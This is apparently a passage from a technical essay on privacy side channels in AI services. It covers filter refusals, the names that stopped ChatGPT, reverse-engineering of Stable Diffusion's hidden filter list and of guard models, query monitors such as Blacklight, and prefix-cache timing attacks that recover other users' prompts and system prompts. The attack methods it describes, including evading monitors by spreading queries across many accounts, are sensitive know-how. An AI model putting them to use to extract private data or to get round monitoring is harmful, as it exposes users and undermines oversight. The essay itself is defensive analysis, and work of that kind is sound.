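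Removing the switch forces the attacker to use the repetition attack, which is somewhat less reliable but was still right more than 99.9% of the time in the simulation. Removing the switch achieves even less if the model's weights are public, as GPT-Neo's are, because the attacker can run an unfiltered copy and compare its answers with the filtered service's.

Restricting the index to public text, as GitHub does, removes most of the privacy risk, though text that was public only for a while can still leak. This suits a company that mainly wants to avoid copyright problems, but not the hospital, whose filter has to recognise private letters to block them. If the hospital indexes the letters, an attacker can test for them, and if it leaves them out, the model may reproduce them. Training the model with differential privacy would make it reproduce less of the letters but would not protect the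 index, because a single letter can determine whether the filter blocks a given sentence.

As a compromise, the developer could index only runs that occur many times, as Ippolito and colleagues did to save space. The filter would then not reveal a diagnosis that appears in only one letter, because it would block that text only through an occasional false match. It would still block the passages that the model is most likely to have memorised. However, models sometimes memorise a passage they saw only once, and this filter would let it through. Frequent runs can also be private, since a long medical file may repeat the same name and diagnosis on every page. The developer could reduce that problem by counting how many different patients have letters containing a run, instead of how many times the run occurs.

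The developer could also exempt text that already appears in the prompt. The simple repetition attack would then fail, because the model could copy "asthma" whether or not the letter was in the index. Contracts supplied by the legal assistant's users would also no longer trigger a block. However, an attacker could still get a capable model to write a string that the prompt contains only in altered form, using an instruction such as "remove the hyphens from the following sentence". An exemption broad enough to cover every such alteration would let users extract memorised text by the same means.

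## What do refusals and blocks reveal about the filter itself?

Many output filters use a list of forbidden names or phrases, or a second model trained to recognise harmful content, instead of comparing answers with training text. Operators usually keep the details secret, but anyone who can trigger a block can learn something about them.

Suppose the hospital gives its writing assistant a list of patients who have asked for extra confidentiality, and the assistant stops with an error whenever one of their names comes up. An employee who isn't allowed to see the list can find out whether Lindqvist is on it by typing the name. The list is private data because each entry shows that the person is a patient and has asked for extra confidentiality.

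Trying every name in a country would take millions of queries, so the list is fairly safe from someone who doesn't know whom to look for. If the filter applies a general rule instead of a list, a single block reveals less, but enough blocked and unblocked examples will show roughly what the rule forbids.

### Did the filter or the model refuse?

The employee also has to know that the refusal came from the filter, since developers train the models themselves to decline some requests. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, distinguishes system-level refusals, where the system returns an error or nothing, from model-level refusals, where the model writes that it can't help.

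Error messages often make it obvious whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the request. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeatedly asked several models to copy out 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues. The models refused between 1.2% and 3.9% of the time on average. GPT-4.1's refusals were always in ordinary prose, but GPT-5 sometimes returned an error code that OpenAI's documentation didn't mention. DeepSeek's service often returned the message "Content Exists Risk", labelled as an invalid request although the request was correctly formatted. Gemini's separate stop reason for recitation gives the same kind of clue.

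A refusal in prose is harder to attribute, because some filters replace the model's answer with a fixed polite sentence. The operator knows that sentence and can count the filter's blocks exactly. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, did this for two versions of a system, each with a different filter in front of the same model. One version refused 100 of 100 harmful requests, and the filter produced 99 of those refusals. The other version refused 91, and the model produced all of them. In other tests, the filter's share of the refusals ranged from 0% to 99%, depending on how much of the request it could read. An outsider who sees only the refusals could easily credit the filter with decisions that the model made.

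An answer that breaks off partway reveals more about the filter than a refusal does. In 2024, a ChatGPT user asked for the aliases of a Chechen member of Islamic State. The answer got as far as "David" and then stopped with an error message. A model that was refusing would probably not have started the name, so a filter must have stopped the text as it appeared. The cut-off also showed which name had triggered the filter.

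Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can reveal what the answer leaves out. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) examined the 99 topics that DeepSeek-R1 censored most often and found that, for nearly all of them, the reasoning contained more words related to the question than the answer did. Reasoning is often longer than the answer, which might explain part of the gap. Hiding the reasoning does not guarantee privacy either. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) found 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials in 315,320 encrypted reasoning blocks that people had shared publicly.

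### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the alias "David Mayer". It displayed "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. Other people tried more names and found five with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that the error occurred wherever the name appeared in a conversation, and even when a user asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes the errors to a fixed filter on the model's output. It also reports that the names caused no problems in OpenAI's developer interface. The block was therefore part of the ChatGPT product, not the underlying model. Comparing the two services gave outsiders much the same information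 as switching Copilot's filter on and off.

On December 3, OpenAI told The Guardian that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name", referring to David Mayer, and that it was working on a fix. The news site Mind Matters quotes a same-day report under the headline "OpenAI says privacy tool went rogue". By then ChatGPT could write "David Mayer" again, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that the other names still caused errors. OpenAI did not explain those errors.

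| Name | What is known | Likely reason for the block |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | The Australian mayor threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery. He had in fact exposed the misconduct. | Legal threat, with good evidence |
| Jonathan Turley | The law professor wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment claim against him. He says he filed no lawsuit. | Public complaint, inferred |
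| Guido Scorza | The Italian data protection expert wrote about using European privacy law to have ChatGPT's data on him deleted. | Erasure request, inferred |
| Jonathan Zittrain | The law professor writes about AI and apparently knows of no reason for the block. | Unknown |
| David Faber | Nobody has found a complaint or request. | Unknown |
| David Mayer | OpenAI called the block a mistake. | Error, with the cause unexplained |

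Hood's case is the best documented. Ars Technica reports that OpenAI settled the dispute in April 2023 by agreeing to filter out the false statements, and that ChatGPT was already failing on Hood's name by the middle of that year. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* objected that Ars Technica did not "know why" the names were on the list and was repeating others' speculation. Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, replied in the comments that the filter dated from the settlement with Hood and that OpenAI had never disputed this reporting. But his article said only that the filter "possibly" began then, and OpenAI's silence is weak evidence. The evidence supports a legal explanation for Hood and makes similar explanations plausible for Turley and Scorza, but it doesn't establish one for Zittrain or Faber.

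Reporters also learned from names that caused no error. ChatGPT could write the name of Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation, so OpenAI didn't block everyone who sued it. It also didn't block everyone whose work is cited in The New York Times's copyright suit against it. The suit cites work by Zittrain and Turley, but also by many other writers, and the ones 404 Media tested caused no error. These results don't show what rule OpenAI used, or whether it had one.

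### How a protective block singles someone out

Very few names made ChatGPT return an error, so an error was strong evidence that something unusual had happened involving that name. A person who had quietly asked OpenAI to delete their data would have preferred an ordinary answer, but anyone who typed the name could see that OpenAI treated it differently, and some went looking for the reason. The Independent mentions users' worries about a Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. Articles about the filter also repeated the false stories about Hood and Turley, though both men had already disputed them in public.

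How much a block reveals about one person depends on how common the name is. Hundreds or thousands of people may be called David Mayer, so the error didn't identify any of them. People still guessed, and 404 Media counted five threads about the name in a Reddit forum for conspiracy theories, many of them about David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family. Ars Technica found no evidence for that connection. Blocking a common name also causes more problems for other people. For example, a teacher with a student called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list.

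A narrower filter could block only the false statement, which seems closer to what OpenAI agreed to do for Hood. It would let ChatGPT answer other questions about him, and typing his name alone would not reveal the filter. But anyone who tried several accusations would see which one caused the error and learn what he had complained about.

### Neither confirm nor deny

In the 1970s, a journalist asked the CIA for records about the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the agency had secretly used to recover a sunken Soviet submarine. The CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that such records existed. An organisation gives this "Glomar" response whether or not it has anything to hide, because giving it only when it had records would confirm that they existed.

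By the same principle, a filter's response to a name must be equally likely whether or not the name is on the list. Instructing the model to keep the list secret is not enough. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) tested 363 models that had been told to protect a secret code and not to confirm or deny guesses about it, and 296 of them still gave the code away under attack. Responses to listed and unlisted names must also match in wording, timing and behaviour across services. OpenAI's filter would have failed the last requirement even with a more natural error message, because the developer interface still answered.

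Fully hiding who is on the list requires treating every name as if it were on it. After the fix, according to Entrepreneur, ChatGPT answered a question about David Mayer by saying that the name "could refer to several individuals" and asking for more context. If it gave that answer for every name, users could learn nothing about the list from a simple question. But the answer would be absurd for a head of state, and users who supplied the context would expect a real answer. The system would have to refuse questions about everyone, or at least about everyone in a group it could define without consulting the list, such as people who have never held public office. That would hide an erasure request from a private person, but not one from a well-known professor.

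A less demanding method is to also block some names that aren't on the list. Suppose 1,000 of 10 million names are on it, and the system also blocks a random 1% of the others. Only about one in a hundred of the roughly 101,000 blocked names is then on the list. The system has to choose these decoys once and keep them, because otherwise an attacker could repeat the queries and see which names are always blocked.

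Decoys work well against someone who searches for blocked names at random, but much less well against someone who already suspects a particular name. If an employee thinks there is a 10% chance that Lindqvist is on the list, a block raises it to about 92%, because a block is a hundred times as likely for a listed name as for any other. A normal answer still proves that the name isn't on the list. Decoys also block about 100,000 names that there is no reason to block. When this happened to "David Mayer", OpenAI called it a mistake and fixed it.

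### The hidden list in Stable Diffusion

Researchers had recovered a secret list from an image generator two years before the ChatGPT episode. When Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in 2022, the code for its safety filter was public, but the 17 forbidden concepts appeared there only as embeddings. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, recovered 15 of the concepts exactly and found very close matches for the other two. They later learned of a plain list in a little-known public repository, which confirmed that the method had worked.

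All 17 concepts were sexual. The filter didn't check for violence or gore, and developers who relied on it couldn't have learned this from its documentation. Three further concepts, which made the filter stricter, described children. The filter's developers explained that they had hidden the list to spare users from explicit language. Rando and colleagues considered this a fair reason but thought the drawbacks outweighed it.

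They also found that the filter wrongly blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the prompt named Joe Biden or Penélope Cruz instead. The filter had no list of names, but its embeddings happened to place pictures of Trump near a sexual concept. An outsider who saw only the blocks might have concluded that his name was on a list. A consistent block shows that the filter treats an input differently, but not always that somebody intended it to.

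### Which filter does a service use?

Many developers use a ready-made guard model, a language model trained to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. In *Peering Behind the Shield*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether an outsider can tell which guard a service uses. They built chat systems around two language models, with one of ten guards or none, and looked for four popular open-source guards. They identified the guard in every case, including in systems that had one guard for prompts and another for answers. They also recognised guards that developers had made by further training one of the four.

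The perfect score comes from systems the researchers built themselves, with only eleven versions for each language model in the main test. One wrong guard scored 0.44, fairly close to the 0.5 cut-off for a match. The method doesn't cover fixed lists like the one in ChatGPT, and Yang and colleagues say identifying a company's private guard would be harder.

Other researchers have tried to copy a service's filtering without access to its internals. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* by Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), copies of the moderation in ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 matched the originals' rules at a rate above 92%, for less than $85 in fees. Yao and colleagues could see only each service's finished output, so the copies probably imitate the model's own refusals along with the filter's. A copy could also have a high match rate while missing rare entries, such as all six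 names that stopped ChatGPT.

### Should operators explain their blocks?

Rando and colleagues argue that a filter's security shouldn't depend on secrecy, and that operators should document what it covers and where it fails. Their argument is persuasive when the filter is a list of subjects. If the 17 concepts in Stable Diffusion's filter had been published, developers would have known to add their own check for violence, and no private person would have been exposed, because none is on the list. A detailed list can help people who want to avoid the filter, but keeping this one secret didn't prevent that.

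Without such documentation, the public has to infer a company's policy from what it blocks. Dai and colleagues observed that GPT-4.1 refused substantially more material about Israel in August 2025, and that GPT-5 began to refuse material about medication abortion in early September. OpenAI had announced neither change. The researchers point to political events at the time, but we can't tell from the refusals alone whether OpenAI changed its policy for that reason or at all.

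Asking the model for an explanation reveals little about the filter. In the first round of tests, 103 of GPT-4.1's 166 refusals gave the length of the text as a reason, but the model copied out longer texts and sometimes refused shortened versions for the same stated reason. When The Independent asked ChatGPT about "David Mayer", it suggested privacy concerns, biased data and incomplete datasets as possible causes. Nothing indicates that the model had any information about the filter, and a reliable explanation has to come from the component that made the decision.

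For a list of people, however, an accurate explanation can do more harm than an unexplained error. If Scorza's name was blocked after a privacy request, a message saying so would have settled the speculation about him but also told everyone about the request. The operator can publish its criteria for adding names and a way to report mistakes, while keeping the names and individual reasons private. It can also tell the people on the list that they are on it. Turley said OpenAI had never contacted him, so he had no chance to say whether he preferred the block to the risk of another false story.

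## How can a query monitor reveal what other people asked?

Some query monitors check each new query against a list built from the queries that users send. If such a monitor refuses a query because it resembles an earlier one, the refusal shows that somebody has already asked much the same thing. By contrast, OpenAI decided which names would stop ChatGPT with an error, so a user who triggered the error learned about OpenAI's choice.

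### Why monitors compare accounts

In an evasion attack, the attacker wants a picture that looks normal to a person but that the model misclassifies. An attacker who can't see the model's weights changes a picture slightly and uses the model's answer to choose the next change. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) reports that such an attack takes between a thousand and a million queries, nearly all of them small variations on one picture.

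A monitor can look for such near-copies and ban the account that sends them. An early system, Stateful Detection, cleared its records after each detection, on the assumption that a ban ended the attack. But an attacker with several accounts can switch to another and continue. When Li and colleagues ran five attacks against this system on CIFAR-10, it flagged fewer than 2% of the attackers' queries, and attackers who persisted succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

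The obvious remedy is to compare each query with every user's queries. One user's query can then change the response another user receives.

### How Blacklight recognises a repeated picture

Blacklight, the system that Li and colleagues propose, works in five steps:

1. It rounds the pixel values, so that tiny changes disappear.
2. It writes the picture out as one long row of numbers and takes every run of 20 neighbouring numbers. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, which gives 3,053 overlapping runs.
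3. It computes a hash of each run, mixed with a secret random value called a salt.
4. It keeps the top 50 hashes in numerical order as the picture's fingerprint. A small change to the picture affects few runs, so most of the 50 stay the same.
5. It stores the fingerprint and compares it with all earlier ones. If any of them shares more than 25 hashes with it, Blacklight rejects the query.

The operator clears the database and changes the salt periodically, for example once a day. The hashes make it hard for someone who steals the database to reconstruct the pictures, but they don't prevent the leak, because the service compares any picture a user submits with the stored hashes.

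Li and colleagues also considered banning accounts and returning misleading answers. They chose rejection because it works without finding all of the attacker's accounts, and because an innocent user loses only one answer. None of the five attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries. But rejection is probably the worst of the three for privacy, because it gives an immediate and unambiguous signal.

### Testing for someone else's query

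Suppose the hospital runs a service that assesses photographs of skin conditions and protects it with Blacklight. An acquaintance has a photograph of Lindqvist's rash and submits it to find out whether Lindqvist has done the same. If the service answers, nobody has submitted the photograph since the last reset. If the service rejects it, somebody has submitted it or a very similar one.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested this attack on CIFAR-10. They submitted 1,000 pictures to represent users' queries, then tried to tell these from 1,000 others they had held back. Blacklight rejected every picture it had already received and no others, so the attack had a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 0%. An attacker with only the standalone model could do no better than guess.

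Blacklight's rule guarantees the perfect TPR, because an identical picture has an identical fingerprint until the salt changes. The FPR depends on the data, and it was low because few CIFAR-10 pictures are near-copies of each other. Even with no errors among 1,000 pictures, the true FPR could be as high as about 0.3%. The database was also small. A busy service might store millions of fingerprints a day, which would give each new picture many more chances to match one by accident.

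Real users also send near-copies for innocent reasons. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) gives the example of surveillance video, where successive frames look almost the same. Popular pictures, such as memes and product photographs, would also produce near-copies. Rejection of a popular picture reveals almost nothing, because anyone might have sent it earlier. But if only a few people have a copy of Lindqvist's photograph, a rejection points to one of them. Li and colleagues set Blacklight's threshold to keep false alarms below 0.1%, which protects ordinary users from wrongful rejections but also makes the attacker's test more reliable.

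Approximate matching hides small details. Changing "asthma" to "gout" on a scanned form alters few pixels, so Blacklight would probably treat both versions as the same picture. The attacker could confirm that somebody had submitted the form but couldn't find the diagnosis by trying each possibility.

The attacker also gets only one useful attempt per picture between resets, because Blacklight stores the attacker's query too. The best time to use it is just before a reset, when the database covers the longest period. If the attacker submits the photograph before Lindqvist does, Blacklight will reject Lindqvist's upload.

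More frequent resets would leave fewer past queries to reveal, but they would weaken the defence, because an evasion attacker can pause after each rejection and continue after the next reset. Li and colleagues found that the fastest attack would need an average of 1,092 resets. That would take about three years with daily resets and about six and a half weeks with hourly ones.

### Refusing after a random number of queries

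Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that the monitor could wait for a random number of similar queries before refusing one, but they leave this idea to future work. Cloud storage services can use the same remedy against leaks from deduplication.

Suppose the filter refuses a picture once it has seen T similar ones, where T is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. If Lindqvist has sent the photograph once, the filter refuses the attacker's first attempt only if T is 1, which happens 10% of the time. The attacker can keep trying, but each attempt adds to the count:

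| Attempt that the filter first refuses | Probability if Lindqvist sent the picture | Probability if nobody did |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10% | 0% |
| Each of the 2nd to 10th | 10% | 10% |
| 11th | 0% | 10% |

The attacker learns for certain that somebody had sent the picture if the first attempt is refused, or that nobody had if the refusal comes on the eleventh. Every other result is equally likely in both cases, so the attacker learns nothing from it. Zuo, Hua and colleagues (2017) report the corresponding result for storage in *Bandwidth-efficient Storage Services for Mitigating Side Channel Attack*. If the server draws the threshold from 2 to d, the leak occurs with probability 1/(d − 1), which is also 10% when there are ten possible values.

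The calculation assumes that the filter draws a separate T for each picture and its near-copies. If the whole service used one T, the attacker could submit an unrelated picture repeatedly until the filter refused it, work out T, and then test any photograph with certainty. The defence also protects a single query much better than a series. If Lindqvist had sent three photographs of the same rash, the filter would refuse the attacker's first attempt 30% of the time. If Lindqvist had sent ten, the filter would always refuse it.

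This also lets more of a real attack through, because the filter now answers an average of 5.5 similar queries, instead of one, before it refuses. The fastest evasion attack needed 1,125 queries, so with daily resets it might take about seven months instead of three years. Drawing T from 1 to 100 would cut the leak to 1%, but the attack might then take only about three weeks. In the trade-off that Armknecht and colleagues proved for storage services, reducing the leak requires extra uploads but doesn't weaken security.

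A fixed threshold leaks information even when cryptography hides everything else. *Private Vulnerability Testing for User Oversharing* (2026) describes a system that reveals only whether the number of matching records has reached a threshold. Someone who asks the same question twice and gets different answers learns that the count crossed the threshold between the two queries. The paper mentions random noise, rate limits and restrictions on repeated questions as possible remedies, but doesn't develop them.

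### Detectors of model copying

An attacker may want to copy a model rather than fool it, by collecting its answers to many queries and training another model on them. This is a form of distillation, which developers also use legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. The queries needn't resemble each other, so a detector has to look for unusual patterns across many of them.

In 2023, Debenedetti and colleagues noted that detectors of this kind did not pool queries across users, so all of them were vulnerable to attackers with many accounts. They warned that a detector with a shared log would leak much as Blacklight does. Researchers have since begun to build pooled detectors. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), for example, describes one that examines windows of traffic that may mix several users' queries, whereas older detectors such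 as PRADA and SEAT were designed for single accounts.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested the benefit of pooling on real chatbot conversations. The monitor summarises the topics each account asks about in a week, compares them with the previous four weeks, and looks for groups of accounts whose topics shift together. It raises an alarm if one group stands out more than the most unusual groups did in earlier weeks.

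In the main test, 50 accounts split about 1,640 copying queries a week, so none sent more than a typical user. The pooled monitor caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. Monitors that examined each account separately caught almost none. However, the 50 accounts made up at least 14% of the accounts in each test, far more than they would on a large commercial service. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector with both few false alarms and a good detection rate.

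A monitor like this should leak much less about one person than Blacklight does. Its alarm depends on a week of queries from many accounts, so a single question from Lindqvist would hardly affect it. An attacker might still learn something about a group, for example by using several accounts to ask about an unusual subject, staying just below the alarm threshold, and seeing whether a ban follows when another company starts asking about it.

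Using a query monitor to learn what other people asked would be difficult in practice, because the monitor's threshold changes with past traffic and a ban could have other causes. In Khilar's tests, small groups of accounts running an ordinary mathematics benchmark triggered the alarm in about 80% of weeks.

### What Google and Anthropic have reported

Both companies described large copying campaigns in February 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. It also mentions defences that can make a copied model worse, and says it disables attackers' accounts. In describing the campaign, Google doesn't say how many accounts were involved or whether its detection compared accounts.

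Anthropic does compare accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, an average of fewer than 700 per account. According to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, none of the three had responded publicly when the article appeared.

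Anthropic says that a typical prompt from these campaigns can look harmless on its own, and that the pattern becomes clear only when thousands of variations arrive from coordinated accounts. It has built tools to detect such coordination. But it traced the campaigns to the three companies through internet addresses, request metadata and other technical evidence, so its investigations rely on more than the content of queries.

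The reports describe few effects users could observe. Anthropic mentions banned accounts and says it is developing ways to make its models' answers less useful for copying without making the service worse for legitimate customers. Google's real-time defences might change an answer immediately, but Google doesn't say whether other users' queries affect whether this happens. Neither company describes a rule like Blacklight's, in which one earlier query from a stranger triggers a refusal.

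The leak has been demonstrated in the CIFAR-10 experiment on Blacklight, but no published work appears to have shown that a commercial query monitor, or any detector of model copying, leaks one user's queries to another. The companies' reports confirm that at least one large developer pools accounts, which is one condition for such a leak, but they don't show that an outsider can observe the result.

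### Services that search stored answers

A proposed method for recognising AI-written text also involves pooling. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) suggest that a provider could store every answer its model gives. A teacher could then submit an essay, and the service would report a match if the essay was similar enough to any stored answer.

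The method's advantage is that it still works after rewording. Krishna and colleagues compared it with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. On answers from GPT-2, heavy rewording reduced the watermark's detection rate from 100% to 55.8%, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Searching the stored answers still found 97.8% of the reworded ones, and it always finds unchanged answers.

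This service is a membership test by design, and the method isn't limited to essays. If the hospital's assistant had drafted a letter to Lindqvist, someone who knew or guessed the wording could submit the text to find out whether the model had written it. The match wouldn't identify the user who asked for the letter, but the letter's content might. A match on a famous text would reveal little, since models can recite passages like the Gettysburg Address for anyone.

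Krishna and colleagues acknowledge the risk of membership inference and propose several safeguards, including returning only yes or no. This helps because a letter with the wrong diagnosis would probably match too, whereas a similarity score would be highest for the correct version. But an attacker might reword the letter until it only just matches, then try each diagnosis to see which one keeps it above the threshold.

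They also suggest limiting the service to trusted users, such as teachers, who agree not to misuse it. That seems more effective than the rate limits they propose, which do little against membership inference.

Differential privacy, which they also suggest, conflicts with the purpose of the service. Under the bound given earlier, a service with an ε of 1 and an FPR of 1% could detect at most about 2.7% of the answers it had stored once. Detecting 97% at the same FPR would require an ε of at least 4.6 for every question, before counting repeats.

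Krishna and colleagues suggest that providers also search the model's training data, to avoid accusing people who quote a well-known text. If users could see the result of that search, they could test whether a record was in the training data, as well as whether the model had given a particular answer to someone else.

### Hiding the monitor's decisions

An operator can limit what the monitor compares, or hide when and how it reacts:

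| Method | What it hides | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Per-user monitoring | Queries from all other accounts | Attackers can spread their queries over many accounts |
| Delayed enforcement | Which query led to a ban | The attack continues until the ban |
| Silent flagging | The decision itself, if no visible action follows | Somebody has to act on the flag to stop the attack |

Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that a monitor has to choose between privacy and resistance to attackers with many accounts. *D-ADD* (2025), a per-account defence against copying, is more optimistic, arguing that providers can limit how many accounts each person creates and that copying takes many queries (6 million for one attack and 20 million for others). But at the average rate per account that Anthropic reported, 6 million queries would take about 9,000 accounts, far fewer than the 24,000 Anthropic found.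 Per-account monitoring also doesn't protect colleagues from each other if the whole hospital shares one account.

Another way to avoid comparing users is to judge each query by its content alone. *FlowGuard* (2026) does this for a system that detects intrusions into energy networks, by measuring how far each query differs from normal data. It keeps no history, so it can't reveal earlier queries, and spreading an attack over many accounts doesn't help the attacker avoid detection. This should work well when copying a model requires strange, artificial inputs. It would probably miss the campaigns that Anthropic describes, whose individual prompts look ordinary.

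Delayed enforcement works better against copying than against evasion. A copying campaign may last for weeks, so a ban after a few days can still prevent much of it. Some evasion attacks on CIFAR-10 needed fewer than 1,000 queries, which an attacker could send before a daily review. Even with a delay, an attacker who tests each photograph from a separate account can tell which photograph caused a ban. The attacker loses an account with each positive result, though, which might discourage large-scale searches.

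Silent flagging gives the best protection against other users, but only if flagged queries receive the same answers, at the same speed, as they would have without the flag. A slower reply could reveal that a query was flagged, just as a refusal does. The operator also has to keep the flagged queries for review, which exposes them to its staff.

Lee, Fang and Chang propose a detector that could be a less drastic compromise. It first looks for similar queries, then checks whether the model's confidence scores follow a pattern over time, since an evasion attacker uses each answer to choose the next query. They added the second check to reduce false alarms from material like surveillance video. It might also protect privacy, because one repeated photograph wouldn't create such a pattern. But an attacker could try to supply most of the pattern and let the victim's query complete it, so this protection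 would need testing against someone who knows how the detector works.

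## How can a shared cache reveal another user's prompt?

A language model has to process the whole prompt before it can start to answer. If many prompts begin the same way, a provider can process that beginning once, store the result in a prefix cache, and reuse it to answer later prompts sooner. This is deduplication applied to computation instead of data. When several users share the cache, a faster answer can reveal that somebody has already sent the same beginning, much as a refusal from a query monitor like Blacklight can reveal that somebody has already sent the same picture.

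Debenedetti and colleagues left caches out of their study, but a shared prefix cache fits their definition of a privacy side channel, because the time a standalone model takes to process a prompt doesn't depend on what other people have asked.

### What the cache stores

A language model handles a prompt in four steps:

1. The tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens.
2. In each layer of the network, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. Later tokens use the keys to find relevant earlier tokens, and the values to take information from them.
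3. Once it has processed the last token of the prompt, the model produces the first token of its answer.
4. It writes the rest of the answer one token at a time. It keeps all earlier keys and values in memory, in the key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to compute them again.

A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it. Two prompts that begin the same way therefore have identical keys and values up to the first difference, and the system can reuse them. If the first token differs, the system can reuse nothing, even if the rest of the text is the same.

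*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much time caching saves for a model with 7 billion parameters on an A100, a common data-centre GPU. Computing the keys and values of one prompt token takes about 0.045 milliseconds, while loading them from memory takes about 0.00035. For a shared beginning of 1,000 tokens, computing them takes about 45 milliseconds and loading them about 0.35. With a compressed 70-billion-parameter model, the computation takes about ten times as long. When the keys and values are loaded from the cache, the user waits less time for the first token of the answer.

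### Recovering a prompt piece by piece

Suppose a doctor sends the hospital's assistant the prompt "Write to Lindqvist about asthma and smoking", and each word is one token. A colleague who knows the first four words can guess the rest one word at a time. The colleague ends every guess with an unrelated word so the model always has something left to compute.

| Attacker's prompt | Tokens reused | Tokens computed |
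|---|---|---|
| Write to Lindqvist about gout zebra | 4 | 2 |
| Write to Lindqvist about asthma zebra | 5 | 1 |
| Write to Lindqvist about asthma and diet zebra | 6 | 2 |
| Write to Lindqvist about asthma and smoking zebra | 7 | 1 |

A correct guess leaves one fewer token to compute than a wrong guess of the same length, so the answer starts slightly sooner. With 20 possible diagnoses and 20 possible topics, the attacker needs at most 40 prompts to find both words, while testing every combination would take up to 400.

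This count depends on the size of the cache's blocks. SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, can match prompts token by token. vLLM, another such program, stores keys and values in blocks of 16 tokens and reuses only whole blocks. If both unknown words fall in the same block, the attacker has to guess them together, which takes up to 400 prompts, and must also know the other 14 tokens.

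Song and colleagues simulated a cache that shares only units of at least K tokens, and allowed the attacker 80 guesses per unit. The recovery rate fell from 91.5% with K = 1 to 49.0% with K = 4. Larger units should therefore protect free text fairly well, but they protect standard letters much less, because the attacker already knows most of the words. A correct guess is also easier to recognise with larger units, because each cache hit saves more time.

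Network noise is a bigger obstacle to finding single tokens. Suppose delivery times vary by about 5 milliseconds and a right guess saves 0.45 milliseconds. The attacker would have to average about 500 measurements to reduce the variation to 0.2 milliseconds. But the first attempt puts the guess into the cache, so every later attempt is fast whether the guess was right or wrong. Before each new measurement, the attacker has to push the old entries out of the cache with unrelated prompts, and someone has to send the secret prompt again.

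If the doctor sends a prompt only once, an attacker therefore gets only one clean measurement per guess. That may still be enough for a long text, since 1,000 cached tokens save the larger model about 450 milliseconds.

### Stealing a system prompt

Developers usually put a fixed set of instructions, the system prompt, before every user's message. The system prompt is an easier target than a doctor's request because the attacker can put it back in the cache at any time by sending the chatbot an ordinary message.

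Song and colleagues attacked a chatbot that ran on SGLang in a local network. The attacker first cleared the cache with 15 unrelated prompts of about 200 tokens each, which took around five seconds. An ordinary message to the chatbot then put the system prompt back in the cache. Finally, the attacker sent a guess directly to the model server, without the chatbot's template, so that the guess came at the start of the prompt.

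The attacker compared each guess with a prompt that was certain to be wrong, to cancel out gradual changes in the server's speed. With one comparison per guess, the attacker recognised 88% of right guesses and accepted 10% of wrong ones. When the attacker made ten comparisons and required more than five to indicate a match, these rates improved to 99% and 0.3%.

A language model trained on similar system prompts suggested which token to try next. On average, the attacker needed 5.57 guesses and 111 queries per recovered token. That is about 20 queries per guess, enough for ten comparisons of two prompts each, so the count appears to leave out the prompts that clear the cache.

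The attack usually recovered part of a system prompt's opening sentence and then ran out of good guesses. On the 100 of 200 prompts where it did best, it recovered an average of 11.58 tokens and at most 81. The reported success rate of 89.0% therefore doesn't mean that it recovered 89% of the system prompts. Song and colleagues attribute the short recoveries to the model that suggested the tokens, and expect a better model to recover more.

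### Reading the order of the replies

*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes PromptPeek, an attack that depends on the order of replies instead of small time differences. SGLang can sort waiting prompts by how much of their beginning is already in the cache, and serve the longest match first. An attacker sends many prompts at once, each ending in a different candidate for the next token, along with dummy prompts that keep the server busy. The candidate that matches the victim's prompt has one more token in the cache than the others, so it moves ahead of them in the queue and is answered earlier.

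Wu and colleagues simulated several users of a 13-billion-parameter model on one A100 GPU. An attacker who knew a prompt's template recovered the text the user had filled in, fully or partly, 99% of the time. An attacker who knew the filled-in text recovered the template 98% of the time, and one who knew neither succeeded 95% of the time. In one example, 60 requests were enough to find a person's gender, age, weight and height.

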